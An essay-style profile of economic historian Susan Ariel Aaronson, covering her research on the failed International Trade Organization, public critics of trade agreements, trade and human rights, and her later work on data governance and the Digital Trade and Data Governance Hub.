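# Susan Ariel Aaronson: from trade historian to scholar of data and AI governance

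## Who is Susan Ariel Aaronson, and what did she find in the history of US trade policy?

Susan Ariel Aaronson is an American economic historian who studies how governments make rules for trade, data and artificial intelligence, and how much say the public has in those rules. She is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University (GWU) in Washington, D.C. According to her GWU profile page, *Susan Ariel Aaronson*, she conceived and directs the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, which maps how countries govern data.

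Susan Ariel Aaronson worked on trade for about two decades before she turned to data. She earned a history degree from Binghamton University and two master's degrees from Columbia University, in international affairs and political science. In the 1980s she wrote for *The Bankers Magazine*, and then went to Johns Hopkins University, where she completed a doctorate in economic and business history in 1993 with a dissertation on trade. Her first research articles there were about American business schools after the Second World War.

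In 1995 she became an assistant professor of history and economics at the University of North Texas and a guest scholar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She left North Texas in 1997 for a visiting post at George Mason University's Institute of Public Policy, but remained a guest scholar at Brookings until 1999. From 1999 to 2002 she was a senior fellow at the National Policy Association, another Washington think tank, and directed its globalization studies.

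### The ITO, the GATT and the WTO

Almost everything Aaronson wrote in these years concerns three bodies, one of which was never created. The background is a constitutional dispute over trade agreements, which involve both Congress's power to regulate commerce and the president's conduct of foreign policy. In the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, Congress gave the president temporary authority to negotiate tariffs with other countries, one country at a time. *From GATT to WTO* (2001), an encyclopedia article Aaronson wrote for economic historians, describes how American and British officials tried to build a broader arrangement on this basis in the 1940s.

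They designed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a provisional agreement under which governments bargained tariffs down, and the more ambitious International Trade Organization (ITO). In Geneva in 1947, 23 countries negotiated tariffs in pairs, product by product, and then extended each concession to all the others that had most-favoured-nation status. The business historian Mira Wilkins (1997), in a review reposted as *Na pré-história da OMC*, counts 123 such sets of negotiations. The ITO was to have a permanent secretariat with power to arbitrate disputes, and a charter covering investment, employment and business practices as well as tariffs. In March 1948, 54 nations signed that charter in Havana.

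The president could join the GATT under authority Congress had already delegated to him. A clause in the GATT required members to follow its rules only where these were consistent with their existing laws, so the United States could take part without changing any statute. Joining the ITO required a new vote in Congress, which never took place. President Truman submitted the charter in April 1949, a House committee held hearings in 1950, and at the end of that year the government gave up seeking approval.

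The GATT, meant as a stopgap, governed world trade until January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over. Aaronson insists that the WTO is not a revival of the ITO. It also differs from the GATT. Its rules cover matters that governments had long treated as domestic, such as food safety, intellectual property and subsidies, and no country can veto a WTO dispute panel's ruling. A government that loses a case over one of its laws can change the law, compensate the other side or face retaliation.

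### Why the ITO failed

Aaronson's dissertation, *For the People, But Not by the People*, examined why the United States abandoned the International Trade Organization (ITO), which its own officials had designed. Her answer, as the title suggests, was broadly that officials planned the ITO on the public's behalf but left the public out. Brookings and the Truman Library gave her fellowships for the dissertation. She developed the argument into a book, *Trade and the American Dream: A Social History of Postwar Trade Policy*, which the University Press of Kentucky published in 1996.

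In Wilkins's summary, State Department planners had a draft charter in 1944 but told the American public of their plans only in December 1945. By then Congress had approved membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and the ITO had missed the enthusiasm for international bodies at the end of the war. In this account, the ITO's advocates never mounted an effective public appeal, as those of the United Nations, the IMF and the World Bank had, although tariffs affected voters' livelihoods far more directly than exchange rates did.

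Negotiation then made the charter harder to defend. After a conference in London in late 1946, the draft was, in Aaronson's words, "riddled with exceptions and escape clauses". The same conference made possible a separate agreement on tariffs, which gave American officials an easier alternative to the ITO. In 1948, and again in 1949, they chose to put their effort into renewing the 1934 act instead of the ITO. By then they were focused on European recovery and the Cold War. Dean Acheson, who had helped to plan the ITO, became secretary of state in 1949 but did not make it a priority.

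In *Who Decides?*, a 1999 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, Aaronson traces the secrecy back to the debate over the 1934 act. Cordell Hull, then secretary of state, opposed public hearings on trade agreements. He also opposed publishing a list of the goods on which the United States might make concessions, because it would hand "our ammunition" to foreign governments. Congress nevertheless required both the hearings and the list.

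Wyatt Wells (1996) reviewed *Trade and the American Dream* in *Business History Review*, and Douglas Irwin (1997) reviewed it in *The Journal of Economic History*. Wilkins discussed the book's argument in detail for the online list H-Business. She thought Aaronson's account of the State Department's planning between 1943 and 1945 was excellent. She agreed that timing was critical and that the planners never grasped how strongly members of Congress felt about tariffs.

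Wilkins's main complaint is serious, though. Earlier studies had led her to believe that the ITO died because big American companies turned against it, fearing that it would regulate cartels and that someone might define any large business as a cartel. Aaronson does not discuss this explanation. She records that the most internationalist of the business groups had come out against the ITO by 1948, but does not say why.

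Both accounts could be true, since either popular support or business backing might have been enough to save the charter. But a book about why support was missing has to deal with the supporters who left, and Wilkins has the stronger argument on this point. She also objected to the subtitle's promise of a "social history of postwar trade policy", because well over half the book is a detailed account of the ITO talks. The chapter on 1950 to 1994 is ten pages long, and eight of those pages cover the last three years.

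### Public understanding as a trade problem

Aaronson argues more broadly in *Trade and the American Dream* that the public matters in trade policy even when officials behave as if it did not. She drew on archives, opinion polls, public documents, interviews and congressional testimony. She contends that since 1947 policymakers, business leaders and economists have treated freer trade almost as dogma, while most Americans have had little idea how economic interdependence might affect their jobs and living standards. Unless someone addresses their worries, she argues, trade policy and any world trade organisation will remain vulnerable to a surge of populism and isolationism.

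She put the case to newspaper readers in December 1996, as trade ministers met in Singapore to review the two-year-old WTO. Aaronson (1996), in *Free Trade*, cited a *Time* poll of 1,000 people, in which about 58 percent thought agreements like the GATT were mostly good for corporations and 51 percent thought they were mostly bad for workers. She also cited a study funded by the Kaiser Foundation, which found that people with training in economics tended to look at trade's effect on efficiency, while the general public looked at jobs, wages and communities. She complained that supporters of the WTO kept talking about macroeconomic benefits to people with other worries. She wanted the next ministerial meeting held in the United States, with teach-ins in churches, schools and workplaces.

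One of her own figures casts some doubt on that remedy. In a Bank of Boston poll, 52 percent said that what they now knew about the GATT had made them less favourable to free trade than a year before. Learning about trade agreements can evidently put people off them. Aaronson wrote only that Americans might reach different conclusions if they considered trade as citizens, taxpayers and producers as well as consumers. Her argument supports debate more strongly on democratic grounds than as a way of winning support for the WTO.

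She did a fair amount of this teaching herself, writing a primer on trade for high schools, *Trade Is Everybody's Business* (1995), and another for adults the year after. From 1995 to 1998 she was a regular commentator on *Marketplace*, the public radio business programme, and afterwards an occasional one on National Public Radio's *Morning Edition*. Her subjects on *Marketplace* in 1997 went well beyond trade, to unemployment and to the rich and charity.

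In September 1997 Aaronson spoke on *Marketplace* about "fast-track", the procedure by which Congress authorises the president to negotiate a trade agreement and then votes on the result on a strict timetable. She discussed it again on CNN that November. On 30 November 1999 she spoke on *Morning Edition* about the WTO's meeting in Seattle, where about 30,000 people protested, some of them violently.

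### The critics of trade agreements

An obvious objection to the 1996 book's argument is that public ignorance of trade policy did no harm for decades, so it is unclear why it should matter in the 1990s. The GATT lasted for more than forty years and grew steadily with very little public understanding behind it. *Who Decides?* mentions polls in which few Americans understood the reasons for multilateral trade agreements, or their costs and benefits.

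In her later work, Aaronson argues that trade agreements drew wider public concern as their scope grew. For its first thirty years, the GATT dealt with tariffs and quotas, which governments apply at the border, and had almost nothing to do with how a country regulated food, factories or rivers. Once negotiators began to write rules about those things, people who had never cared about tariffs had a reason to care about trade agreements.

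Aaronson's *Taking Trade to the Streets: The Lost History of Public Efforts to Shape Globalization* (University of Michigan Press, 2001) follows American critics of trade agreements through two rounds of GATT talks, the Tokyo Round (1973–79) and the Uruguay Round (1986–93), and through the fight over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It covers conflicts between trade rules and regulations on food safety, the environment and labour standards.

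Food safety shows how the conflict arose, and *Who Decides?* covers its beginnings. By the 1960s governments had found inventive ways to keep out imports without tariffs, using subsidies, purchasing rules and product standards. American exporters wanted Congress to attack these barriers. But a product standard may be a disguised barrier or an honest health measure, and in either case a foreign producer may find it harder to meet than a domestic one. Congress refused to let presidents negotiate over such rules until it passed the Trade Act of 1974.

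At the House hearings on the bill in 1973, Congressman Charles Vanik worried that consumer protection would come second to trade, and asked for an "escape clause" to safeguard it. Earl Butz, the secretary of agriculture, would not give that assurance, and replied that if consumers' rights became unreasonable, there might be too little food at higher prices. He cited concerns about pesticides and DES, a hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle, as examples of unreasonable ones. Vanik also asked the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, how the bill might affect environmental laws. It answered that a president could not overturn a statute through trade talks alone, but that the bill would permit agreements which "could, in effect, change domestic law".

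The Tokyo Round began to bring health and safety regulations under trade rules, and the Uruguay Round completed this. After 1995, a country that banned a hormone in beef might face a complaint from an exporting country, and it could not block the panel's ruling. Fast-track provided no separate hearings on the domestic laws that an agreement might affect. Congress had passed the 1974 act partly to weaken protectionism, but according to Aaronson, the act produced a new generation of opponents who saw trade agreements as deregulation without public debate.

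These opponents built a loose movement that grew from the 1980s on and crossed national borders. It brought environmentalists, consumer advocates and human rights groups together with activists on the right. Critics on the left said they wanted governments to make markets fairer, while those on the right wanted governments to do less in the economy. Judging from Aaronson's account, they shared an objection to where the decisions were being made. For example, people who wanted stricter food rules and people who wanted none could both object to a panel in Geneva ruling on them.

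Aaronson seems to have changed her view on whether they were protectionists. In the 1996 op-ed she wrote of a growing "protectionist and isolationist constituency" on both left and right. In April 1998 she gave a talk titled "Are the Social Protectionists Really Protectionists?", and in *Who Decides?* she rejected new protectionism as the best explanation for the president's loss of fast-track authority. She argued that Congress had taken back control of trade policy and could not agree on what trade agreements should cover.

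She did not clear the critics entirely. She thought public support for protection ran deep. At the 1973 hearings, some congressmen had argued that America's high standards made foreign competition unfair, an argument protectionists can use. But the wish to attach social conditions to trade was much older than the movement. The United States banned imports made by prison labour in 1890, and the GATT contains a similar provision.

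Alfred Eckes, a historian of American trade policy, singled out this part of the book in an August 2001 review for EH.Net, the economic historians' network. He praised Aaronson for "looking behind the slogans" of protectionism and free trade and showing that the debate was more varied than many editorial writers seemed to think. Robert Faulkner, in *International Affairs*, called the book a "rich and prodigiously referenced narrative". Both quotations come from extracts that the publisher chose, which may leave out any criticisms. Alan Rugman (2002) also reviewed the book in *Business History Review*.

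## What did she argue about trade, business and human rights?

Many of the activists in *Taking Trade to the Streets* wanted governments to make global markets fairer. In the decade after the book, Aaronson looked for ways governments might do this, first through companies and then through trade agreements.

She began this work around the time she joined the Kenan Institute, part of the University of North Carolina's business school. She was a senior fellow in its Washington office from 2002 until July 2006. She had probably moved to GWU by 2007. Her CV gives 2008, but the publisher's record for Aaronson and Zimmerman's *Conclusion* (2007), the last chapter of a book, lists her at GWU's Elliott School and business school. According to her biography on CircleID, an internet policy site, she was also a research fellow at the World Trade Institute in Bern from 2008 to 2012. She held the Minerva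 Chair at the National War College in Washington from spring 2012 to spring 2013. She also began her research on internet freedom in these years.

### Governments and corporate responsibility

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) means what firms do, voluntarily or under public pressure, about their effects on workers, communities and the environment. Aaronson thought firms faced this pressure because governments had left a gap. In *Minding Our Business*, Aaronson (2002) argued that international rules had never set out investors' responsibilities alongside their rights, while many firms were operating in countries with inadequate government. Campaigners who object to conditions at a factory in such a country have no effective regulator to complain to, so they put pressure on the brand. The subject overlapped with her earlier work on the ITO, whose charter would have covered investment and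 business practices.

Aaronson reused the title *Minding Our Business* for a journal article about the United States (Aaronson, 2005). She pointed out that the US government does not make American firms follow its social and environmental laws abroad. Many multinationals had adopted voluntary programmes instead, which she considered important but too small for the problems they faced. She wanted policymakers to define the responsibilities of global companies, state clearly what they expected, and look for policies of their own that undermined corporate social responsibility. She stressed that much of this needed no new mandates. Her proposals were modest given that she thought voluntary action insufficient, because a government that states its expectations without penalties still relies on the goodwill of firms.

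The same complaint seems to lie behind her harshest comparison, in *Corporate Responsibility in the Global Village*, where Aaronson (2003) called Britain the role model and the United States the laggard. A year earlier she had written an article on how Europeans got a head start on *policies* to promote corporate responsibility. The US government did badly by that standard because it sent companies conflicting signals.

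The evidence on company behaviour is less clear. In NextBillion's *Going global* (2008), the head of a British business charity says people see British corporate responsibility as the "gold standard". But Simon Zadek, of the think tank AccountAbility, calls it a case of superb innovation and poor implementation, while American firms that take the subject seriously generally carry it out well. *Going global* also attributes London's lead to think tanks, campaign groups, consultancies and inventive bosses, and does not mention the government. Good public policy and good corporate conduct may not be as closely linked as Aaronson's title suggests, though this evidence does not refute her argument.

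According to the Carnegie Council's profile page, *Susan Aaronson*, the Ford, UN and Levi Strauss foundations funded her study from 2001 to 2004 of how American policies promote or undermine CSR. Her CV lists $800,000 in grants from them, and another $800,000 from the State Department for work on CSR in China. Companies also funded some of her work. In 2009 Shell gave $5,000 for research on the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which helps citizens monitor what their governments earn from oil and mining. She had been a consultant for the initiative. That year she and David Deese published a chapter called "The Oil Majors: Laggards on Responsibility", so Shell's money does not appear to have kept her from criticizing oil companies.

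### *Trade Imbalance*

Aaronson's main book of the period is *Trade Imbalance: The Struggle to Weigh Human Rights Concerns in Trade Policymaking* (Cambridge University Press, 2007), which she wrote with Jamie Zimmerman of the New America Foundation, a think tank. They compared how officials in South Africa, Brazil, the European Union and the United States handle human rights when they make trade policy. Much of the evidence comes from interviews held between 2005 and 2007 with policymakers, negotiators, scholars and interested groups.

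Stewart (2007), in *Trade Policy for Humanity*, interviewed Aaronson about the book. She said scholars knew very little about how trade in general affects human rights, but could assess how a particular agreement affects a particular right. She criticized officials for treating trade policy as purely commercial. They weigh the interests of their own producers and consumers, and sometimes national security, but rarely the interests of people elsewhere. She said no government, for example, assigns anyone to find trade compromises that advance the right to food. Negotiators answer to the farmers and consumers who vote for their governments or fund campaigns.

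Access to medicines shows how trade rules can both harm a right and help protect it. WTO members must protect patents, which let drug makers keep cheaper copies off the market. Campaigners in South Africa and Brazil helped make this a trade issue. In 2003 WTO members agreed to a waiver that allowed developing countries to obtain cheap generic versions of patented drugs in public health emergencies. Aaronson told Stewart that although many drugs remained too expensive for the poorest people, WTO rules were not the cause. That claim goes too far, because the waiver leaves patents in force outside emergencies, and members would hardly have needed it if the rules had done no harm.

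The same conflict arises inside rich countries. Aaronson and Zimmerman open their last chapter with a group of Minnesota pensioners who took a bus to Winnipeg in October 2003 to buy prescription drugs, which were much cheaper in Canada but illegal to bring home. Federal agents boarded the bus at the border and discouraged the passengers from doing it again, but didn't confiscate anything. American drug companies argued that governments such as Canada's distort the market by using their power as dominant buyers to push prices down. So officials in Washington had to choose between an important industry's case against foreign price controls and their own citizens' access to medicine.

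Aaronson and Zimmerman recommended that governments coordinate trade and human rights policy, assess how trade decisions affect rights, use CSR initiatives and cooperate on the worst areas of tension. Jodoin (2010), in *The Struggle to Weigh Human Rights Concerns in Trade Policymaking*, praised the book's precision but found its diagnosis more interesting than its prescriptions, some of which he considered underdeveloped or unoriginal. The criticism seems fair. If officials ignore foreigners' rights because foreigners do not vote, they will still answer to the same voters after assessing how a trade decision affects those rights.

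### The WTO and democratic rights

Aaronson also argued that the WTO protects some human rights without naming them. In *Imbedded in WTO Human Rights for Some* (2008), Human Rights for Workers congratulated her on an earlier study along these lines, but objected that the rights belonged to business and that the system ignored the world's workers. Aaronson and M. Rodwan Abouharb of University College London accept part of this objection in *Unexpected Bedfellows* (2010), which appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2011. They describe the WTO as "to some degree, a bill of rights for foreign market actors", but claim that the benefits spill over to everyone else.

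They note that WTO rules require a government to publish its trade regulations, let affected foreign producers comment on them and allow appeals. A government could deny these rights to its own citizens, they argue, but running two systems is expensive and invites opposition at home, and investors prefer a country with even-handed laws. Citizens therefore get the same rights, learn to use them on trade questions, and may come to do the same in other areas of policy.

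When Cambodia applied to join the World Trade Organization, for instance, existing members told it to circulate draft laws and standards for public comment. Cambodia promised a commercial court with trained judges, and a government source counted 47 laws and regulations that membership would require. Such promises do not guarantee a dialogue with the public. Officials in Malawi said they wanted to work with campaign groups on trade but did not know how.

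To test the idea, Aaronson and Abouharb assembled data on all independent countries between 1950 and 2008. They compared years of membership in the GATT or WTO with three measures of rights:

- how freely citizens can pursue alternative policies and leaders, scored from 0 to 5 (1950–2007);
- respect for free and fair elections, scored from 0 to 2, which stood in for due process (1981–2007);
- public access to government information, scored from 0 to 100 (four years between 2004 and 2008).

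Longer membership was associated with better scores on the first two. The predictions below hold other factors at typical values and account for each country's previous-year score, because democratic rights change slowly.

| Years in the GATT or WTO | Political participation (0–5) | Chance of fully free elections | Chance of frequent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 25% | 17% |
| 12.6 (average) | 2.82 | 30% | 14% |
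| 28.6 | 2.93 | 36% | 11% |
| 59 (longest) | 3.13 | 50% | 7% |

The chance of fully free elections doubles between the first row and the last, but only a founding member of the GATT could have reached 59 years of membership. For a country with an average length of membership, the chance rises by five percentage points. Participation rises only slightly, by about 0.4 of a point even at the maximum.

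Access to information showed no significant effect. Aaronson and Abouharb attribute this to limited data, which covered between 26 and 52 countries in any one year. They may be right, but the result is awkward because WTO rules directly require governments to publish information and do not require elections.

Membership may also not be the cause, since countries choose to join. Aaronson and Abouharb found that richer and more democratic countries tended to have been members for longer. They tried to correct for this with two equations. The first predicts how long a country has been a member, and the second estimates membership's effect on rights, with controls for income, trade, population, war and British colonial history.

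The correction has a weakness when applied to participation. The first equation uses a country's overall democracy score, which is partly based on the same participation measure that the second equation is meant to explain, so democracy may partly be predicting itself. A simpler worry is that a government that has decided to liberalise may apply to join the WTO and allow freer elections within the same few years, and none of the controls would capture that decision.

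Some of their further checks support the argument. When they split the sample, the effects on participation and elections remained among authoritarian governments but disappeared among democracies. This is roughly what the theory implies, since democracies already consult their citizens.

The evidence for the WTO alone is weaker. Joining after 1995 required much bigger domestic reforms than joining the GATT had, so Aaronson and Abouharb expected larger improvements. They compared new members with countries that stayed out, and the benefits disappeared once they added the previous year's scores to the model. Other versions of the model again showed effects on participation and elections, but not on information. They could not test whether the WTO had done more than the GATT.

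Aaronson and Abouharb extended the question to governance in general in *Does the WTO Help Nations Improve Governance?* (2013), and to conflict zones in *Is More Trade Always Better?* (2013). In 2015 they reported that the WTO helps members keep the peace "only when it increases trade", a phrase from the paper's subtitle. In the earlier study, however, countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies scored lower on participation and elections. If both results are right, the WTO's rules help with democratic rights while trade itself helps with peace, and a country could get one benefit without the other.

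### The charge of disguised protection

In 1999 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati and 98 other prominent people from the developing world signed a statement against linking labour rights to trade agreements. They argued that the link could undermine development and would "contaminate" trade rules with unrelated matters. For example, a rich country that can no longer put a high tariff on cheap shirts might keep them out by objecting to working conditions in the factory.

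In *Striking a Proper Match*, written after a 2008 conference in Montreal, Aaronson and Rioux report that many officials from poorer countries still held this view. These officials suspected rich governments of appeasing special interests at home, and feared that labour clauses would make their exports less competitive. They also resented having to put labour rights first when many of their governments were struggling to supply food and medicine.

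Aaronson told Stewart that how people are treated while they make goods has always been a trade policy issue and "is not a 'cause'". More practically, she wanted to make the link between trade and working conditions hard to abuse. She and Rioux wanted agreements to rely on the core standards of the International Labour Organization rather than any rich country's own. They also proposed a clause, modelled on China's terms of entry to the WTO, requiring each country to enforce its existing laws throughout its territory, including in the special zones where governments exempt exporters from ordinary rules.

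This clause is her best reply to Bhagwati, because it lets each country write its own labour law. It could still punish a poor government that passes a good law and cannot afford to enforce it, a problem Aaronson and Rioux acknowledge.

She also preferred incentives to sanctions. In *Marrying Trade and Human Rights* (2008), an essay for the Carnegie Council, she noted that forty years of American sanctions had done little for rights in Cuba. She suggested thinking of human rights as a market, in which outsiders can increase supply through market access, training and money, and increase demand by helping citizens to claim their rights. Her model was the European Union's trade preferences for developing countries. But the EU can withdraw those preferences from a country that systematically violates core conventions, and for an exporter who depends on them, losing them would be much like a sanction.

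By 2012 Aaronson was conceding more of the objection. In *Should We Celebrate the Wedding of Trade and Human Rights?*, published by ECDPM, a European think tank, she wrote that some human rights provisions are expensive for poor countries, and that agreements may push governments to adopt their trading partners' priorities. She had found that more than 70 percent of the world's governments belonged to a preferential trade agreement with human rights requirements, yet she said that scholars knew very little about the effects. Aaronson and Rioux wrote that poorer countries sign such agreements because they give exporters better access to important markets. A government's decision to accept a labour clause for that reason, though sensible, is not evidence that the clause helps workers.

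## How did she move from trade to the governance of data?

In their 2011 study, Aaronson and Abouharb found that access to information was the one right that WTO membership did not seem to improve. A year later, Aaronson was asking whether trade agreements could stop governments from blocking websites or restricting where companies could send data.

### Internet freedom and digital protectionism

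According to Aaronson's CV, the MacArthur Foundation gave her $20,000 to research internet freedom and trade around the time she held the Minerva Chair. In September 2012 she organised a conference on the free flow of information under the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that the United States was negotiating with other Pacific countries. She followed it that December with a conference titled "Can Trade Policies Set Information Free?"

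Her later titles suggest that she came to doubt that trade agreements could set information free. In July 2014 she wrote on "Why the US and the EU are Failing to Set Information Free", and in October on "Why Trade Agreements Can't Set Information Free". The article came out in *World Trade Review* in April 2015, with the milder "are not" in place of "can't". Edward Snowden had by then revealed how much foreign data the US National Security Agency was collecting, which made it awkward for American negotiators to ask other countries to let their data flow freely to American companies. Aaronson wrote about what the revelations meant for digital trade.

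She then turned to digital protectionism, meaning limits on foreign data or digital services that favour domestic firms. It is hard to recognise because the same rule could serve different purposes. A government may require companies to store its citizens' data on local servers to protect their privacy, to give its police access, or to bring business to local data centres. Aaronson had met the same problem in food standards.

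In May 2016 she debated the question with Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In February 2018 the Hewlett Foundation awarded $66,500 for a project to map and evaluate digital protectionism around the world, according to its grant record. Her CV dates her main article on the subject, "What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Digital Protectionism?", to 2018, but *Data Is Divisive*, a 2020 paper she wrote with Thomas Struett, cites it as 2019.

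By then Aaronson also had a base at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI published her brief "The Digital Trade Imbalance" in January 2016, and she has been a senior fellow there since 2017, according to her ITIF profile. Her first papers as a fellow were about the renegotiation of NAFTA, including one on its digital trade provisions and another on workers' anxiety about trade.

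### "Data Is Different"

In *Data Is Different*, Aaronson (2018) argued that trade agreements cannot govern data by themselves. Negotiators had written the agreements' rules for e-commerce, in which people order and pay for things online, but many newer services run on data that nobody has bought or sold.

One of her examples is Strava, an app on which runners and cyclists record their training and compare it with other people's. Suppose a runner in Brazil uses it without paying. The phone sends the route and pace to servers in another country, where software ranks the run against thousands of others, and a friend in Spain looks at the result. The data has crossed at least two borders in a few seconds, but there is no sale for a trade statistician to record. It is hard to say what Brazil has exported, or whose law applies. The company also keeps a record of the runner's routes, which probably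 start at the runner's home.

Aaronson finds six differences between data flows like this one and ordinary trade:

- A flow may deliver a good, a service or both, and the supplier and customer can be in different places.
- The same data can cross borders again and again within moments, so officials struggle to identify an import or an export.
- Many types of data are public goods, and restricting them can reduce access to information and slow innovation.
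- The data travels over the internet, a shared platform for whose stability firms, users and governments are not equally responsible.
- Much of it is personal, and the people it describes do not control it.
- Much of it involves no transaction. The US Department of Commerce sorted data flows into four types and found that three had no connection to one.

Some of the six differences are more convincing than others. An architect can advise a foreign client by telephone, so being supplied at a distance hardly distinguishes data from other services. Economists usually call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out. Data meets the first condition, but companies routinely shut people out of their data. The last two differences matter most, because trade agreements rest on the assumptions that somebody is trading and that the seller owns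 what is for sale, and the Brazilian runner fits neither well.

A trade agreement mainly limits how far governments may obstruct exchange. That may be enough for steel, because importing countries already have laws on safety, contracts and fraud. But most countries had not worked out how to protect personal data when firms mine it, or how to prevent identity theft and discrimination. A government that promises free flow of data before it has such rules may give up some of its power to write them. It can invoke the agreement's exceptions, such as those for privacy, but governments disagree about how broadly these apply. In *Data Minefield*, an early CIGI essay, Aaronson adds that the relevant WTO rules predate "the invention of the internet". This is an exaggeration, since the WTO dates from 1995, but its drafters certainly did not have products such as fitness apps in mind.

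She was also thinking of developing countries. Many had unreliable internet connections and too few researchers, and would have been negotiating rules for an industry they did not yet have.

Aaronson recommended that each government begin with a national strategy for public and personal data. Governments should then work together on compatible rules that give people more control over their data. At the WTO, they should clarify the existing rules and exceptions and agree which practices to ban as distortions of trade. They should also settle how a country may respond when another distorts data flows. She still saw a role for trade law, but she wanted domestic rules and public trust to come first, and she wrote that any agreement must be "built by and for the people whose data serve ...".

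### Data realms

Meanwhile, the world's largest economies were writing their own rules. In *Another Digital Divide* (2018), Aaronson and Patrick Leblond, a political economist at the University of Ottawa, argued that the United States, the European Union and China had created three "data realms", each with its own approach to governing data. Each power was using domestic and foreign policy to gain economies of scale, which matter a great deal because more data can usually improve a service.

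The realms have different rules for data crossing their borders. The United States pressed for clauses on the free flow of data in its trade agreements and had no general federal privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets personal data leave only if it remains legally protected. China censors incoming content and since 2017 has required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data within the country. Shaffer's *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy* also describes distinct American, European and Chinese models in trade negotiations.

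Aaronson and Leblond call other countries "rule takers". For example, a Canadian company with European customers has to follow European privacy law, and Canada's trade agreement with the United States limits Canada's ability to restrict the movement of data. Canada did not write the European law, and it was only one of the parties that wrote the agreement. In 2019 they proposed that Canada join with other countries in a "single data area".

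They thought the realms could either weaken the WTO or revive it. The three powers might see no need for common rules when each had its own. But companies that work in all three realms would benefit from common ground, and the WTO has procedures for finding it, so its members might have a reason to write new rules on data. The pessimistic view has held up better. In October 2023 the United States, which still had no federal privacy law, withdrew its support for rules on the free flow of data in the WTO's e-commerce talks. That December Aaronson published an op-ed in *Fortune*, listed in her CV, on how the United States was attacking the digital trade order it had led.

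### The case for free-flow rules

Supporters of free-flow rules think waiting is the greater danger. Joshua Meltzer, a Brookings scholar and former Australian trade negotiator, observes in *Governing Digital Trade* (2021) that governments increasingly restrict data flows and require local storage, which undermines the economic benefits of digital trade. He wants new rules in the WTO and in free trade agreements, and he wants regulators to cooperate on standards and on recognising each other's rules. Atkinson and Cory, in *Cross-Border Data Policy*, would start with the countries that already value a rules-based digital economy, which would enact new global rules together.

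Aaronson agrees with them that restrictions do harm. In *Data is disruptive* (2021), she criticised governments that insist their data is "sovereign", because large stores of data are most useful when shared and combined with others. She disagrees with them about what trade rules can do. In *It is time for a broad debate over data*, she replies that data which crosses a border "is not always traded", and that its misuse can cause serious upheaval if governments do not regulate it properly. A clause that guarantees free flow does not regulate how the runner's route is used once it arrives.

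Meltzer's proposal for regulatory cooperation answers part of this, and on that point he and Aaronson are fairly close. They differ mostly on whether domestic rules or free-flow commitments should come first. If governments wait for good domestic rules, local-storage laws may spread and become hard to remove, but if they promise free flow first, companies may lose interest in the privacy rules that were supposed to follow. Aaronson has the better argument for countries with weak data protection. Her case is less persuasive for two countries that already protect data well, because they could sign a free-flow agreement without much risk.

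In her later CIGI papers, she studied problems that free-flow clauses don't address. She compared the dangers that the United States, Canada and Germany saw in large stores of data (2020), and asked whether trade agreements could help against cross-border disinformation (2021). Since 2023, most of her CIGI papers have been about AI. George Washington University's *Susan Aaronson writes on global data sharing and digital trade* (2023) summarises her article in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*. In that article, she argued that trade officials should pay closer attention to internet users' worries, but accepted that trade agreements "may not be the best place" to deal with them.

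In another paper she proposed a new agency to create demand for data sharing, arguing that the world has vast amounts of data but much of it remains hidden. This proposal partly conflicts with her wish to give people control over their data, since people with real control may refuse to share it.

### The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub

Aaronson's CV dates her directorship of the Hub from 2008, which cannot be right. Her biography in *Data Is Different* says that she "is also creating a digital trade hub", so it did not yet exist in late 2018. The Hub's own list of events begins in June 2019 and describes a seminar on 25 June as its first. George Washington University's *Data Governance Mapping Project Finds Most Countries Struggle to Govern Data* (2022) also dates the Hub from 2019. The 2008 date was probably carried over by mistake from her time at GWU, which the CV also dates from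 that year.

The Hub aims to explain digital trade and data governance to officials, journalists and the public. It began with seminars and briefings in Washington, including a private one for the Senate AI Caucus on export controls in November 2019. In January 2020 it held a conference on data and economic development. Its seminars moved online that March, starting with a WTO director speaking about the e-commerce talks. Later webinars covered smart cities, women's experience of the web and Denmark's "tech ambassador", a diplomat who deals with technology companies. The Hub held conferences on extended reality in 2022 and generative AI in 2023.

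The CV lists these grants for the Hub and the research around it:

| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Koch Foundation, with a GWU business centre | The Hub, over three years | $700,000 |
| Ford, New Project Ventures and Minderoo | The Hub's map of data governance | $175,000 |
| Mastercard/Tufts and a GWU institute | The map | $150,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | Digital protectionism | $66,500 |
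| Minderoo Foundation | Webinars on AI and data governance | $50,000 |
| Omidyar and Bertelsmann | Conference on generative AI | $42,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation | Internet freedom and trade | $20,000 |
| GWU business centre | The map | $18,000 |
| Hinrich Foundation | Data sovereignty | $7,500 |

The largest figure is the hardest to confirm. Charles Koch Foundation's *Major Grant Agreements* lists the foundation's large multi-year grants to universities but does not include GWU. A GWU profile of Aaronson names Koch as a funder, so the grant is probably real, but the amount comes from her CV, which does not specify how much came from the university's centre. Her more recent biographies mention only Ford and Minderoo as examples of funders.

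Technology companies have an interest in this subject and have given Aaronson some support. Her 2018 biography lists Google among her past funders, and a vice president of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, sits on the Hub's advisory board. The Hub also lists critics of the industry, such as Public Citizen, among its collaborators. Aaronson thinks that free-flow rules are inadequate on their own and that the United States should have a federal data protection law, conclusions a technology company would be unlikely to request.

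### The map of data governance

The Hub's main research product is a map of how governments deal with public, personal and proprietary data. Proprietary data includes confidential business information such as payrolls. According to a Hub notice inviting comments on the map, the metric dates from 2019 and covered 68 countries from the start. But Struett, Zable and Aaronson say in the second annual report, *Global Data Governance Mapping Project*, that researchers designed it in 2021 and that the first edition covered 51 countries and the EU. Coverage rose to 68 countries and the EU in 2022.

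Researchers look for evidence of government action on 26 indicators, such as a data protection law, an open data portal or a public consultation. They group these under six attributes:

- strategies;
- laws and regulations;
- structural changes, such as new government bodies;
- human rights and ethical guidelines;
- public participation;
- mechanisms for international cooperation.

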